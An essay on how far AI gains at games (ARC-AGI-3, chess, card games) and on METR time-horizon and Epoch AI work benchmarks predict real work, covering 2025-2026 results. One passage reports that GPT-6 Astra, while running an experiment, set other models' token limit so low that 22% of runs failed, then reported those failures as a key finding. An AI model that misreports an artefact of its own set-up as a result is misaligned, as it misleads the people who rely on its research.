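In January 2025, participants in a forum discussion tried to name games that language models played well, and they found few. One had heard that the models were bad at tic-tac-toe. Another mentioned a test in which models played chess against an opponent that moved at random. Most models mainly drew, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, won only 47% of its games. A third suspected a problem with the test's set-up, since OpenAI had trained its models on a very large number of chess games. The person who started the discussion couldn't think of any game in which a language model had advanced the state of the art.

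It is a mistake to treat a method's ranking at one moment as its limit. In the ARC-AGI-3 preview in the summer of 2025, a small network and some simple search programs finished more levels than any language agent, which gave some support to the view that language models were a dead end for games. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post about a leading model of 2025, predicted that the models of two years later would probably be "somewhat better than today, but only somewhat". On the full ARC-AGI-3 games, however, the best language model's score rose from 0.5% to 100% between March and November 2026. The poor results of 2025 were accurate, and they were reasonable evidence about the models of that year. Treating them as a limit on language agents was like stopping an RL agent's learning curve at 100,000 steps and calling the result final, except that the language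 agent's curve runs over model generations.

Part of the 2025 view has held up. One participant called comparisons with chess engines somewhat unfair, because the engines are very narrow and people can't beat them either. Specialised systems still lead in some areas, including the Pokémon battle tournaments. A forecaster can reasonably expect them to stay ahead in narrow contests that are easy to practise, while general models improve at everything else.

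The opposite mistake is to treat a win at a game as proof of a general ability to learn. ARC Prize warns against this in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score. It counts the result as progress towards generalisation but says Astra is not artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite goal, and ARC Prize says the real world is more complex and open-ended.

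Results from a single game can easily mislead a forecaster, since models performed very differently on two card games that Epoch AI used. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. In Earthborne Rangers, models from the same year stayed far below expert players even after practice. Part of the reason may be that Slay the Spire has a large online following that writes strategy guides, though the games also differ in length and difficulty.

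NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* sets a higher bar for a general player, which would have to learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without prior exposure or massive simulation. The article calls this "far beyond current capabilities". Part of that judgement is now out of date, since the best models work out the small unseen games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether an agent keeps improving over tens of hours. That ability matters more to a forecaster thinking about employment, where a new worker may take months to become good.

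### Whether the gains carry over to work

Games are at best indirect evidence about work, so forecasters also look at tests built from work tasks. The best known come from METR, which evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast AI 2027, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes.

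In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* found the same growth rate early in 2026 and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no slowdown.

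Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March this seemed far too low to her, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours in November is close to her original guess, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers may not be on quite the same scale.

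ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the trend depends on the human completion times, some of which METR had to estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecast that relies on the growth rate is therefore more reliable than one that relies on models reaching a horizon of exactly 27 hours.

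Even the growth rate means different things at different points on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend measured over the early, easy part of the scale can look faster than it will be later. Steps to match has a similar problem near the top of a learning curve.

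All these tasks have answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy to apply, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up. METR's newer tasks support the warning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models are improving at tasks that need judgement too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

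Models handle much shorter tasks in daily work than their benchmark scores imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that OpenAI's and Google's models handle with 80% success in the companies' own work with the horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's.

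With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half. If real work were improving at the benchmark's pace, a forecaster could add 18 months to every date. Naam argues that it is improving much more slowly and that the gap is widening, so no fixed delay would be enough. The comparison has weaknesses, since Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of test scores, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so even a very good agent would appear to have a very short horizon.

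Epoch AI avoided having to convert scales by giving models its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of that work.

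While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Yet Astra finished nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unseen games. A player with a wrong idea about a game's rules soon sees a screen that contradicts it, but nothing in the experiment contradicted Astra's conclusion, so it would have had to suspect its own set-up to find the mistake.

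*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met its standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%. Two models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ a lot at work, and a forecaster who knew only the index would have missed the gap.

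The averages also understate progress because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round. Fable 5.1 could usually do the task acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that job. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, its scores will stay low however many tasks AI learns to do, so a forecaster should consider the number of dropped tasks as well as the score on those that remain.
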